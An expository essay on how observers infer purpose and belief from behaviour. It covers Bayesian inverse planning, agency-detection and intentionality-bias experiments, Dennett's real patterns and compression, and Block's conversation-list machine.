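The teleological stance, as Csibra and Gergely describe it, works like a logical deduction, without degrees of confidence. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe turned it into a probabilistic calculation they call inverse planning. A planner starts with a goal and works out what to do. The observer sees what the agent did, asks how likely a planner would be to do that for each possible goal, and uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal.

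The model needs an account of how agents choose. Let $g$ be the goal, $w$ the layout of the world, $s$ the agent's position and $a$ a possible step. $Q_{g,w}(s,a)$ measures how good the step is, counting both its own cost and the expected cost of reaching the goal from there. The probability that the agent takes the step is

$$P(a \mid s, g, w) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q_{g,w}(s,a)\big)$$

The number β controls how reliably the agent picks the best step. If β is 1, the agent takes a step that is 3 units worse than another about one-twentieth as often. If β is 0, it takes every step equally often, whatever its goal. Multiplying the probabilities of all the steps gives the probability of the whole path, and the observer then computes

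$$P(g \mid \text{path}, w) \propto P(g \mid w) \times P(\text{path} \mid g, w)$$

Some goals in the model are simple, such as reaching the large disc. Others include a route, such as reaching the disc through a certain point. The prior probability $P(g \mid w)$ is higher for simple goals.

The model accounts for both groups of infants. If a block is in the way, the simple goal explains the jump well, so the model predicts a straight path once the block is gone. If the disc jumps over nothing, the simple goal explains the jump badly, so the model infers that the disc's goal includes passing through a point above the direct line. Another jump then becomes about as likely as a straight path.

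Baker and colleagues also tested 16 adults, who watched a cartoon mouse run to a piece of cheese four times from different places. The mouse always ran fairly directly in one condition and always went to the same unmarked spot first in the other. The first run was identical in both conditions and led viewers to expect a direct route next time. In the detour condition, they became more confident with each further run that the mouse would pass through the spot. As the model predicts, they started from the simpler goal and gave it up gradually. But they already knew that the mouse was after cheese, so the experiment tested how people identify a purpose rather than how they detect one.

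### Adding a false belief

Baker and colleagues describe their model in terms of beliefs and desires, but they assume that the agent and the observer both know the true layout of the world, so the agent's "belief" is simply that layout. That leaves an action, a goal and a set of constraints, as in the teleological stance. The jumping disc, too, is never shown acting on a false belief about where the block is, so the experiment can't distinguish an infant who attributes true beliefs to the disc from one who attributes none, because both would expect the same path.

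When an actor is mistaken, its actions may not lead to its goal. Suppose a triangle has seen someone put cheese in the left of two boxes. While the triangle is behind a wall, someone moves the cheese to the right box. The triangle then comes out and goes to the left box. It may want the cheese and be wrong about where it is, or it may know where the cheese is and prefer the left box, perhaps as a shelter.

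To consider both possibilities, the observer needs a planner that acts on the world as the agent believes it to be, written $b$, which may differ from the world as it is. The observer also has to judge how likely each belief is from what the agent has seen, and then infer goal and belief together:

$$P(g, b \mid \text{path}) \propto P(g) \times P(b \mid \text{what the agent saw}) \times P(\text{path} \mid g, b)$$

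Suppose that before the triangle moves, the observer thinks there is an 80% chance that it wants the cheese and a 20% chance that it wants the left box for itself. The triangle follows its plan 95% of the time. If it missed the move, there is a 90% chance that it still thinks the cheese is on the left, and if it saw the move, a 5% chance. Once it has gone left, these invented numbers give the following results:

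| What the observer assumes | Probability that the triangle wants the cheese |
| --- | --- |
| The triangle knows where the cheese is | 17% |
| It may be mistaken, and it missed the move | 78% |
| It may be mistaken, but it saw the move | 29% |

An observer who doesn't consider the triangle's beliefs still sees a purpose here, but probably the wrong one. The triangle's next move would help identify the right one. It was after the cheese if it finds the left box empty and goes straight to the right one, but not if it settles down in the left box.

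An observer must use what the agent saw to limit the beliefs it ascribes to the agent. Otherwise a strange enough belief could make any path fit any goal, and the explanation would be as empty as Dennett's example of a lectern that wants to stay where it is. So the observer must notice more than progress towards a goal. *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) distinguishes seeing an action as directed at a goal from seeing it as referring to something, as when a person looks or points at an object. An observer who can do only the first cannot tell what the triangle missed while it was behind the wall.

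### How far the two abilities are separate

The calculations show that an observer can infer an actor's goal without considering its beliefs, provided that the actor is well informed. Inferring a belief without considering goals is much harder, because going to the left box shows what the triangle believes about the cheese only if the triangle wants the cheese. An observer who infers a belief from behaviour therefore usually has to infer a goal too, at least provisionally.

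The triangle films provide little evidence that seeing a purpose and reading a mind are separate abilities. If they were, some people should be good at one and bad at the other. In almost 200 adults, Wilson found a correlation of 0.66 between scores on the mentalising clips and on the other clips. Each score is based on only a few clips, so the underlying skills are probably more closely related than that. *Preserved implicit mentalizing in schizophrenia despite poor explicit performance* reports that people with schizophrenia also tend to describe both the goal-directed and the mentalising clips less accurately. The extra gap of 0.27 among autistic viewers is the best evidence of a separate difficulty with reading minds, but it might only mean that the mentalising clips are harder to describe.

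Brain scans do not cleanly separate seeing a purpose from reading a mind either. The posterior part of the superior temporal sulcus responds strongly to the mentalising clips, but Saxe, Xiao and colleagues (*A region of right posterior superior temporal sulcus*, 2004) link an area there to seeing intentional actions in general. Activity there could therefore mean that a viewer is working out a goal, a thought or both.

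An experiment with films of real hands suggests that the difference between seeing a purpose and reading a mind is partly one of degree. In *What Are They Up To?*, Chambon, Domenech and colleagues (2011) cut the films off before the action was complete and made some intentions more common than others. Viewers relied mainly on the movement to judge a simple goal, such as lifting or turning an object, but relied more on what they had come to expect when judging a longer plan or whether a player meant to cooperate. The same movement can serve many plans, so an observer has to bring more knowledge to it to judge more than the immediate goal. The same applies to judging beliefs, and Heider and Simmel's viewers had to do much the same when they explained the fight.

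An actor's beliefs can even affect whether an observer sees any purpose at all. Schachner and Carey (2013) point out that if a movement is an inefficient way to reach a possible goal, that counts as evidence against the goal. They raise dance and ritual as hard cases for this reasoning. Mistaken actors are another hard case. Someone who feels along a bare wall for a light switch on the opposite side of the room is behaving inefficiently, and an observer who never considers what that person believes may see only aimless movement.

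## A rustle in the grass: why people lean towards seeing intention

Failing to notice a predator can get someone killed, while failing to see why a stranger is feeling along a wall does very little harm. When some mistakes are worse than others, a simple rule gives the right threshold for deciding that something is purposeful. Some psychologists think this difference in harm has also shaped the human mind, leaving people too ready to see intention.

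### When to run

Suppose a walker hears a rustle in long grass and thinks there is a probability $p$ that a predator caused it. If she runs and it was only the wind, she pays C(false alarm) in wasted effort. If she stays and it was a predator, she pays C(miss), the extra harm compared with running in time. On average, running costs her $(1-p)$ times C(false alarm), and staying costs her $p$ times C(miss). Running is the cheaper choice when

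$$p > \frac{C(\text{false alarm})}{C(\text{false alarm}) + C(\text{miss})}$$

If both errors are equally harmful, she should run only when a predator is more likely than not. If ignoring a predator does 200 times as much harm as running needlessly, she should run whenever the probability of a predator is above 1/201, or about 0.5%.

Suppose a needless run does a walker 1 unit of harm, ignoring a predator does her 200, and predators cause one rustle in a hundred. Over a hundred rustles, running every time does 99 units of harm and never running does 200, so she does better by always running, although she is almost always running from the wind. If predators cause only one rustle in a thousand, then over a thousand rustles running every time does 999 units of harm and never running still does 200. She should then run only from sounds that are at least five times as common among predators' rustles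 as among the wind's.

A walker who runs when there is a 1% risk of a predator may be nearly sure that the rustle was the wind. She runs for the same reason that people wear seat belts on ordinary journeys. Another walker might run because he falsely believes that every rustle is a predator. An onlooker could not tell them apart until the consequences of being wrong changed. For example, if each had to bet a meal on what made the noise, she would bet on the wind and he would bet on a predator.

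### From predators to gods

McKay and Whitehouse, in *Religion and Morality*, describe error management theory, which applies this reasoning to evolution. If one kind of error has regularly done more harm than the other, natural selection should favour minds that avoid the more harmful one. The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie argued that mistaking a predator for a rustling tree was worse for our ancestors than the reverse. The psychologist Justin Barrett gave the resulting mechanism its usual name, the hyperactive agency detection device (HADD). In the narrow sense, the device makes people perceive agents, as when they see faces in the clouds, and in the broader sense it also makes them attribute patterns and unexplained events to an agent's actions.

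Guthrie and Barrett both used people's tendency to see intention to explain religion. In Barrett's version, people sometimes sense a presence when nobody is there, and these experiences make it easier to acquire beliefs about spirits and gods. *The Agential View of Misfortune* (2024) discusses a similar explanation of why people blame bad luck on sorcery, in which it is safer to be too cautious because that might mean missing a meal, while being too careless can be fatal.

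The argument that a false alarm does less harm than a missed threat supports running from rustles much better than it supports belief in gods. A walker who runs from the wind will often find out that nothing was there, so something else must explain why a belief in spirits lasts. Running also doesn't require the idea of an agent, since an animal that bolts at any sudden noise gets the same protection. Some biologists argue that natural selection would favour such a reflex because it is faster. The psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner accept that over-detection may be a foundation for belief in God, but they think people also need theory of mind to conceive of a god.

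People sometimes see intention where there is none, as when darts that merely pointed at a disc seemed to hunt it. It is harder to show that a general bias causes these errors. In *The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device*, Maij, van Schie and van Elk (2019) tested whether people in ambiguous and threatening situations detect agents who are not there, as the theory predicts. Szymanek (2024) describes the experimental evidence for the device as inconclusive.

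*I see moving people* (2026) reports an experiment that went against this. Viewers looked for human figures made only of moving dots, hidden among other dots. As the researchers added noise, viewers became more likely to miss a figure rather than to report one that was not there. Someone who greatly feared a miss should have done the opposite, because when the evidence is too poor to help, the best answer depends only on the base rate and how bad each error is. If a miss is 200 times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy is usually to report a figure.

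But missing a dot figure in a laboratory has no serious consequences. The result is therefore evidence against a detector that is always highly sensitive, but much weaker evidence against one that becomes more sensitive in real danger.

Andersen (2019) proposes a different account based on predictive coding, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts what the senses will deliver and learns from its errors. On this account, false alarms should be most common when someone strongly expects an agent and can't see or hear well. A person who already believes that spirits live in a forest would be likely to sense one there at night, so the belief could produce the experience as well as result from it. In terms of Bayes' rule, HADD explains false alarms by a low threshold for detecting an agent, while Andersen explains them by the observer's prior expectation of one, which may or may not be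 accurate.

### Accidents judged in a hurry

Most research on HADD is about whether people see an agent where there is none. People can also be wrong about whether a real person meant to do something. Rosset (2008) argued in *It's no accident* that adults have an "intentionality bias", meaning that they take every action to be intentional at first and need further thought to recognise an accident.

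Rosset gave people short sentences such as "He set the house on fire" and asked whether the action was done on purpose or by accident. Half had 2.4 seconds to answer and half had 5. Eisenkoeck (2019), in *Judging the intentionality of ambiguous action*, gives the averages. For actions that are usually accidents, such as breaking a vase, hurried readers answered "on purpose" 22% of the time and those with more time 15%. For actions that are usually intentional, the figures were 66% and 69% respectively.

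In a second study, people described the same actions in their own words and tended to describe even breaking the vase as intentional. This may reflect English usage more than a bias. Speakers often mark an accident by adding "by mistake" or using the passive, as Rosset acknowledged, so the plain sentence "She broke the vase" is some evidence that she meant to.

*Intentional Inferences are Not More Likely Than Unintentional Ones* (Hughes, Sandry and Trafimow, 2012) found that time pressure did not make people more likely to judge ambiguous actions intentional. Participants were also faster and more consistent when they judged unintentional actions, the opposite of what Rosset's theory predicts. Eisenkoeck points out that the sample was smaller than Rosset's, and ran a larger replication online with 294 people. The table shows how often those participants answered "on purpose".

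| Kind of action | Example | 2.4 seconds | 5 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clearly accidental | Sneezing from allergies | 12% | 5% |
| Usually accidental | Breaking a vase | 32% | 27% |
| Usually intentional | Ripping a piece of paper | 68% | 73% |
| Clearly intentional | Baking a cake | 91% | 96% |

Eisenkoeck counts this as a successful replication, because hurried readers again saw more intention in actions that are usually accidental. But they also saw less intention in actions that are usually or clearly intentional. All four averages moved towards 50%, as they would if hurried readers guessed more often.

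Signal detection theory can separate guessing from bias. If "on purpose" counts as a hit for the clearly intentional actions and a false alarm for the clearly accidental ones, the averages give a d′, the measure of sensitivity, of about 3.3 with 5 seconds and 2.5 with 2.4 seconds, while the threshold hardly moves. The same calculation on Rosset's averages for the two ambiguous kinds of action shows d′ falling from 1.5 to 1.2 and the threshold shifting by only about 0.1 standard deviations towards "on purpose". These figures are rough because they come from group averages, but they suggest that time pressure mostly reduced sensitivity.

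A small bias may remain. Eisenkoeck repeated the analysis without the people who had misjudged more than one of the clear cases. Hurried readers still answered "on purpose" 28% of the time for the usually accidental actions, compared with 23% for the other group. Both groups gave that answer 74% of the time for the usually intentional actions. But this analysis kept only 59% of the hurried group and 79% of the other group, so the remaining readers in the two groups may have differed in more than the time they had.

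*Does speeded decision-making reveal tacit teleological tendencies?* found two problems in experiments that test whether hurried people accept explanations that appeal to a purpose. The usual rules for excluding participants made the hurried and unhurried groups differ in important ways. Hurried people also accepted more false explanations in general, which was enough to explain their apparent preference for purposes.

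The averages also don't look like those of people who assume intention by default. Even with only 2.4 seconds, Eisenkoeck's readers judged about two-thirds of the actions that are usually accidental to be accidents. Leaning somewhat towards intention would be sensible anyway when there is no time to think, because people do most things on purpose.

### A finger on a pulley

Moore and Pope (2014), in *The intentionality bias and schizotypy*, used films to avoid the problem of wording. They showed 35 people 24 clips of a hand with one finger strapped to a key. In each clip, the finger pushed the key down and came back up. The researchers told viewers that the person pressed the key in some clips and that a hidden pulley pulled the finger down in others. In fact the pulley moved the finger every time, and all the clips showed the same movement. Viewers still judged it intentional 64% of the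 time.

All of those judgements were false alarms, but the instructions made some almost inevitable, since anyone who believed the clips were a mixture had to call some of them intentional. Moore and Pope took anything above 50% as a sign of bias, which is right only if viewers should have expected equal numbers of each kind. The instructions mentioned no proportions, and outside a laboratory nearly every key press is deliberate. A viewer who guessed that two-thirds of the clips showed real presses, and answered in that proportion, would have come close to 64% with no bias beyond that guess. The experiment could not measure sensitivity, because none of the clips showed a real press.

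Moore and Pope suggest that error management could explain the result, because it may be safer to mistake an accident for an intention than the reverse. But viewers lost nothing by making either mistake, so the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

Eisenkoeck later found similar averages of 61% to 63% in two experiments with the same task. Some viewers had to remember six digits while they watched. This should have made them see more intention if recognising an accident takes extra thought, but it made no reliable difference.

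The percentage seems to depend a good deal on how the finger looks. In *(Un)intentionality bias in action observation revisited*, Tidoni, Merritt and colleagues (2025) showed 41 people clips in which the finger was either straight or bent, as it usually is when someone presses a button. In every clip, an experimenter moved the button with a metal stick. Viewers judged the bent finger's movement intentional 72% of the time in the first half of the experiment and 63% in the second, compared with 25% and 29% for the straight finger. The average over both postures was about 47%, so viewers did not lean towards intention overall. Moore and Pope filmed only one hand in one position, and might have found a much lower figure with a different clip.

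Viewers were also quicker to answer "intentional" for the bent finger and "unintentional" for the straight one. If intention were the automatic answer, they should have been quicker to answer "intentional" for both. Tidoni and colleagues conclude that people compare the posture with what they would expect of someone pressing a button. They add that we never deal with people moved by strings, so we have good reason to expect that a moving body is moving itself. That expectation was wrong when the pulley moved the finger.

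### Schizotypy and patterns in noise

Moore and Pope also gave their viewers two questionnaires about schizotypy, or schizophrenia-like traits in healthy people. One asked about unusual perceptions, such as seeing things that others cannot, and the other about delusion-like ideas. Viewers with higher scores judged more of the clips intentional, with correlations of 0.53 and 0.45. Moore and Pope thought a general tendency to make false alarms was an unlikely explanation, because viewers had to choose between two named answers. This makes a habit of saying yes less likely, but viewers could still have had a low threshold for one of the answers.

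Tidoni and colleagues used the questionnaire about perceptions and found almost no correlation (−0.04) between scores and the overall share of "intentional" answers. But people with higher scores judged the bent finger's movement intentional less often (−0.45) and the straight finger's more often (0.43), so posture made less difference to them. That looks more like poorer sensitivity to a cue than a lower threshold for seeing intention. Moore and Pope used a single clip, so they could not have told the two apart.

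Research on people with schizophrenia provides some evidence for a lower threshold. Eisenkoeck describes a study by Peyroux and colleagues in which every sentence clearly described either an intentional or an unintentional action. People with schizophrenia judged more of the actions intentional than other people did. If the two kinds of sentence were about equally common, random mistakes would have roughly cancelled out, so this result is hard to explain by poorer sensitivity alone.

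Psychologists have also linked schizotypy to finding meaning in random events. The evidence on supernatural belief is less consistent. Michiel van Elk reported in 2013 that believers in the paranormal were more prone than sceptics to detect agents who were not there, but *I see moving people* found no direct link between supernatural belief and viewers' thresholds.

People can see things in noise because someone has told them what to look for. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* describes an experiment in which people were told that images might contain letters or faces. They reported seeing them over a third of the time, although the images were pure noise. A high rate of false alarms in such images could come from what people were told to expect, from a low threshold for reporting that they see something, or from difficulty in telling a face from noise. To measure how well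 people can tell a face from noise, researchers would also have to show images that contain a face.

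## Dennett's noisy dot patterns: can behaviour alone show purpose?

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) made six images, or frames, by adding known amounts of random noise to the same pattern. He used them in a philosophical argument about whether beliefs and goals are really there in people's behaviour or are only a handy way of talking about it. A computer program printed each frame as ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones to make five black bars. It printed some dots in the wrong colour at random: 25% in frame A, 10% in B, 25% in C, 1% in D, 33% in E and 50% in F. At 50%, each dot is as likely to be wrong as right, so frame F has no trace of the bars.

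One program printed all six frames, but Dennett thinks it makes little sense to say that F contains the same pattern as the others in an invisible form, because a pattern is something that an observer could in principle recognise. He therefore needed a test for patterns that didn't depend on anyone's eyesight.

### Describing a frame in fewer bits

Suppose someone has to send a frame to a person who can't see it. Sending a bit map, which uses one bit per dot, takes 900 bits whatever the frame looks like. A sender who has noticed the bars can instead send "ten black, ten white, and so on", followed by a list of exceptions. According to Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone has found that description. He took the idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who called a series random if nothing much shorter than a full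 copy will reproduce it.

The saving depends on how the sender lists the exceptions. Giving the number of each wrong dot takes about 10 bits, so at 10% noise the ninety exceptions would take about 900 bits and save nothing. A good code does better by spending very little on the dots that fit the pattern. If a share $p$ of the dots are exceptions, the best possible code needs on average about

$$900 \times \big[-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)\big] \text{ bits}$$

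The expression in brackets is the binary entropy of $p$, the average information needed to say whether a dot is an exception.

| Frame | Noise | Expected exceptions | Bits to list them | Saving on the bit map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D | 1% | 9 | 73 | 827 |
| B | 10% | 90 | 422 | 478 |
| A and C | 25% | 225 | 730 | 170 |
| E | 33% | 297 | 823 | 77 |
| F | 50% | 450 | 900 | 0 |

These figures leave out the bits needed to describe the bars themselves. If that takes 30 bits, the description of frame E is still 47 bits shorter than its bit map, while F's is 30 bits longer. So the bars are real in the first five frames and absent from F. The verdict on E is shaky, though, because the saving would vanish in a less compact language that needed 80 bits to describe the bars. More data would settle it. At the same noise level, a frame ten times as large would save about 770 bits on exceptions,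 and describing the bars would take hardly any more bits.

The saving also measures evidence. The best code uses $\log_2(1/q)$ bits for something with probability $q$. Saving 77 bits (about 53 nats) therefore means that "bars with 33% noise" makes frame E about $2^{77}$ times as probable as coin tossing does. The bits that describe the bars act like prior odds against them.

Read strictly, Dennett's test allows that even frame F may contain a pattern, though not the bars. Computers usually produce "random" numbers with a short fixed routine, as Dennett notes, and anyone with the routine and its starting number could reproduce the noise exactly. Other observers would see only random dots. An efficiently coded message can look just as random to someone without the code.

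### From dots to goals

Describing Dennett's dot patterns as bars with some noise is shorter than giving a bit map that records every dot, but the bars, like a clock's hands, have no goal. To confirm a suspected purpose, an observer also has to find that a description in terms of goals does better than the best description without them.

Dennett's main example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly three of its eight neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell will be off. The rule involves no randomness, so anyone who applies it can predict every later step. Some groups of cells behave like objects. A "glider" of five cells moves diagonally across the grid, and an "eater" can destroy a glider in four steps. Someone who knows these shapes can predict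 roughly what will happen without calculating each cell, although stray debris can spoil the prediction.

In principle, a general-purpose computer could consist entirely of such parts and play chess. The writer William Poundstone calculated that a self-reproducing machine of this kind would need about 10 trillion cells. With cells a millimetre wide, it would fill a screen 3 kilometres across. An observer who knows that the computer is playing chess need only look for a good move to predict what it will do next. Predicting the move from the rule alone would require following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps.

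The second observer will sometimes be wrong, because the chess program may play badly, but has far less work to do. As with the homing torpedo, both descriptions are true at once. Dennett thinks the same is true of people. Anyone can predict that a person will duck a flying brick, but it would be impossible to make that prediction by tracing light into the eye and signals along the nerves.

Dennett estimates that treating a chess opponent as rational usually rules out about 90% of the legal moves. If the opponent always picks from the remaining 10%, each move multiplies the odds that they are trying to win, rather than moving at random, by ten. That is 2.3 nats of evidence per move, or 46 after twenty moves. An alternative explanation, that the moves come from a stored list, can fit them perfectly, but it has to include the list, which gets longer with every move. Researchers have since built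 formal measures of goal-directedness on comparisons of this sort.

Explaining behaviour in terms of beliefs and goals can also identify which factors affect it. In Dennett's example, a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo because more passers-by will understand it. The colour of the letters will have much less effect on the size of the crowd.

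### Real goals or a useful way of talking

Dennett calls his view mild realism. He thinks beliefs and goals are real to the extent that attributing them lets an observer predict behaviour despite the noise. He compares this with the views of four other philosophers.

| Philosopher | What beliefs and goals are |
| --- | --- |
| Jerry Fodor | Structures in the brain, written in a "language of thought" |
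| Donald Davidson | Real features of a person, which observers can describe in different but equivalent ways |
| Dennett | Real patterns in behaviour, sometimes with no fact about which of two rival descriptions is right |
| Richard Rorty | A pattern that exists only in the eyes of the beholders |
| Paul Churchland | Nothing real, and neuroscience will replace talk of them |

Fodor thinks behaviour is like frames A to E, with an exact pattern in the brain that noise partly hides. Dennett replies with a second set of frames. He started with black dots clustered loosely around five places, with no sharp edges. A program then repeatedly picked three neighbouring dots in a column and gave them all the colour of the majority. This produced fairly crisp bars, although the program contained none. In the same way, evolution and learning could make people behave as if they reasoned from neatly stated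 goals, even if no such statements exist in their brains. So an observer who sees a clear goal in someone's behaviour has learned little about how the brain stores it.

Churchland agreed that talk of beliefs and desires predicts behaviour well, but expected neuroscience to predict it so much better that people would drop such talk. Dennett replies that a very detailed description may be too cumbersome to be worth the extra accuracy. Champagne (2013), in *Choosing between the long and short informational routes to psychological explanation*, thinks this understates Churchland's aim, which was a complete account of the world with no noise, and which he was prepared to wait for. Champagne then argues that no science meets that standard. Newton's laws are useful because they replace endless records of where the planets have been, and they leave out a great deal. If leaving things out made a description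 false, we would have to deny that planets exist, as well as beliefs and desires.

On Rorty's view, the apparent success of this way of talking might be a matter of agreement among people. Dennett replies that astrologers also agree with each other, but nobody has got rich by betting on their patterns, only by selling them to others. His reply seems right for everyday predictions, which succeed or fail regardless of what people agree on.

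Davidson compared rival accounts of a person's beliefs to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thinks the disagreement can go deeper. He imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who predict Ella's behaviour. Their accounts of her beliefs and desires mostly agree, but they treat different things as noise, so they sometimes make opposite predictions, even on a matter of life and death. If each is right about equally often, and neither can find a way to improve, Dennett thinks no further fact makes one account the true one. We could then be certain that Ella has goals, even though nothing settles what some of them are. There is also a mathematical proof that behaviour alone does not fix an agent's goals.

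Brown and Jones reach this stalemate partly because each accepts some errors to keep the account simple. The Bactra Review notes that, for data from a random process, there is essentially one smallest model that predicts as well as the data allow. Observers who insisted on the best possible predictions would therefore reach the same model, though it might be far too unwieldy to use and need not mention goals.

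### Endless patterns in the same data

Any set of data can be split into any pattern one chooses and a remainder. McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, argues from this that no test can separate real patterns from bogus ones. Oceanographers, for example, find several patterns in the height of the sea. Because the earth spins, the sea surface is about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles. Because gravity is uneven, it is some 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka. Tides, currents and winds add smaller differences, such as the 0.2 metres between the two ends of the Panama Canal. An oceanographer who studies one of these patterns treats the others as noise. McAllister concludes that every pattern in data is real, because something in the world must cause it.

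This seems to be a problem for anyone trying to detect a purpose, because on this view a disc that wanders at random is also heading for the top left corner, with a lot of noise in its movement.

But splitting data into a pattern and a remainder rarely saves any bits. An arbitrary pattern agrees with about half the dots in a random frame, so the list of exceptions is as long as the bit map. Whatever system of description an observer chooses, it can shorten fewer than one in a thousand random frames by more than 10 bits, because there are far fewer short descriptions than frames. Attributing a goal to the wandering disc would also save no bits, and it would not help anyone predict the disc's next move.

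McAllister answers the point about prediction by arguing that if a pattern does badly in new data, we have merely learned that it comes with more noise than we thought. He adds that any limit on how much noise to allow is arbitrary. But a limit of 50% is not arbitrary, because at that level of noise, knowing where the bars should be no longer helps to guess the colour of a dot.

His argument against compression is stronger. A cause may leave a pattern that compresses one set of data, while in another set other causes obscure that pattern so much that a bogus one compresses the data better. An observer who compresses a single recording of behaviour perfectly can therefore still miss a purpose or see one that isn't there. In *Patterns All The Way Up*, Ladyman suggests that scientists get round this by accepting something as real when independent kinds of measurement point to it, as happened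 with atoms, and when it supports predictions about what would happen in other circumstances. He adds that the Game of Life is misleading here because a glider shows up in only one kind of data. McAllister has criticised appeals to independent evidence in earlier work. For a suspected chase, though, moving the "sheep" and watching the "wolf" is surely more informative than studying the old path again.

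McAllister may well be right that every pattern has a cause, but few causes are purposes. When a person steers a dot by hand, for example, even the jitter has a cause in their muscles, but it serves no purpose.

Observers can also introduce a pattern through the way they interpret the data. With a complicated enough code matching cells to chess pieces, almost any clump of cells in the Game of Life could be "playing chess". The philosopher Tyler Millhouse has proposed a stricter test than Dennett's. One consequence, according to Geometry Matters, is that the more complex the interpretation a pattern needs, the less real the pattern is likely to be. The Santa Fe Institute reports that Millhouse's example of a spurious pattern comes from researchers who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found a signal that correlated with taking another's perspective. They published the result to warn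 neuroscientists against reading too much into their data.

### Who decides where the agent ends

Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, argues that observers help to create the goals they see. She notes that goal-directed behaviour leads from many different starting states to a few similar end states. For example, a football can start almost anywhere in a stadium and end up in the net. The system's entropy falls, which here means that it could be in fewer states. But the basic laws of physics are reversible, so information about the starting state can't disappear and must have gone somewhere the observer isn't tracking.

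Samengo illustrates this with a gas in two connected chambers. A demon at the door between them lets molecules pass only from right to left, until all the gas is on the left. Each molecule could at first have been on either side, so the gas loses one bit of entropy per molecule, and the demon's memory gains it. To an observer who counts only the gas as the system, the gas seems to have the goal of shrinking. If the observer includes the demon, total entropy stays the same and, by Samengo's standard, there is no goal.

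Samengo is right that observers have to decide what counts as the agent. When a person steers a disc with a mouse, an observer could attribute the purpose to the disc, the person or the two together. Once the observer has decided, however, whether many starting states lead to the same end is a matter of fact. Samengo largely accepts this. She writes that a single trip does not show that a car drives itself, because an observer would need to see it arrive from various places in varying traffic. And if the demon stopped working on some days, an observer who assumed that the gas wants to shrink would predict its behaviour badly on those days. She concludes that "merits are shared" between the observer and the world.

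A bigger problem is that her standard is too broad. She holds that we can ascribe a goal to any system whose entropy falls, which would include a marble that always rolls to the bottom of a bowl. If a small ridge is in the way, the marble stops behind it, whereas a thirsty animal heading for water would go round. The marble reaches the same end from many starting points, but it has no other way to get there.

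### A machine that converses from a list

An observer could be right about everything a system does and still be badly wrong about what is going on inside it. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagines programmers listing every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. They might base those replies on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. A machine stores the conversations. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the person answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

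This machine would have a sensible reply to anything, yet Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking. He compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He concludes that neither behaviour nor the capacity for it is enough for intelligence, because it also matters how a system produces its replies. He allows that Martians whose minds processed information quite differently from ours could still be intelligent.

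*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the problem is the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. A more familiar objection is that nobody could build the machine. By a rough estimate that Block discusses, the programmers would have to store about $10^{1500}$ conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block answers that the machine need only be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*. This answer works against someone who defines intelligence by behaviour. It matters much less to an observer weighing explanations, who can give the giant list a negligible prior probability. For that observer, a long and sensible conversation is still strong evidence of intelligence, though not proof.

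Simpler tricks are a more practical worry. Block describes Joseph Weizenbaum's program, about two hundred lines long, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and replying with a stock question about them. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. People who set out to test the program soon exposed its trick, so how long an observer watches and how hard they test matter a good deal.

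Block's example is a weaker objection to judging purpose from behaviour than to judging intelligence from it. Suppose a torpedo carries a stored manoeuvre for every path a target might take. It works nothing out, but its behaviour is purposeful because each manoeuvre was chosen to lead to the target. Someone who sees a purpose behind the list machine's replies is right in much the same way, and is mistaken only in thinking that the machine thought of them. Block adds that such a list could in principle arise by accident, without programmers. The observer would then be wrong about the purpose too, but an accident that improbable shouldn't affect any real judgement.

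### Whether a system changes its own rules

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, also argue that behaviour alone is inadequate. The best player at a poker table can lose because of bad cards, and a brain loses none of its capacity for agency when the body cannot carry out its intentions. Systems that behave alike can also work in very different ways. They therefore propose a condition on how a system processes information, and divide systems into three classes:

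- Class I systems react to their present input and have no memory.
- Class II systems have a memory, but the rule by which they respond never changes.
- Class III systems change their own rule as a result of what they have done.

If $I_t$ is the input at time $t$, $R_t$ the response and $T_t$ the rule, a simple Class III system (ignoring noise) follows

$$R_t = T_t[I_t], \qquad T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t)$$

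where $G$ determines how the rule changes. Kagan and colleagues think that only Class III systems can be agents, but that being in Class III is not enough to make something an agent.

They illustrate the difference with simulations of a memristor, a circuit component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has already received. When they fed it a regular wave and plotted its output against its input, the plot traced the same loop in every cycle, as it should for a system with memory and a fixed rule. They then added a mechanism that slowly adjusted the component's sensitivity, and the loop drifted. Although the researchers control the input, they are still observing behaviour.

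Classes II and III may not be distinct. The rule $G$ never changes, so an observer who counts $T_t$ as part of the system's memory can redescribe any Class III system as a Class II system with more memory. Kagan and colleagues want agency to be an objective feature of a system, but the answer here seems to depend on how the observer chooses to describe the system, much as it did with Samengo's gas. Their examples are also hard to sort, since they put on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, which are the same thing, in Class II.

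Their condition excludes Block's machine because the machine's list never changes. But to an observer, a long enough list could reproduce the drifting loop for an hour. The condition would also exclude a homing torpedo with fixed steering rules, so it must describe something more demanding than purposeful behaviour.

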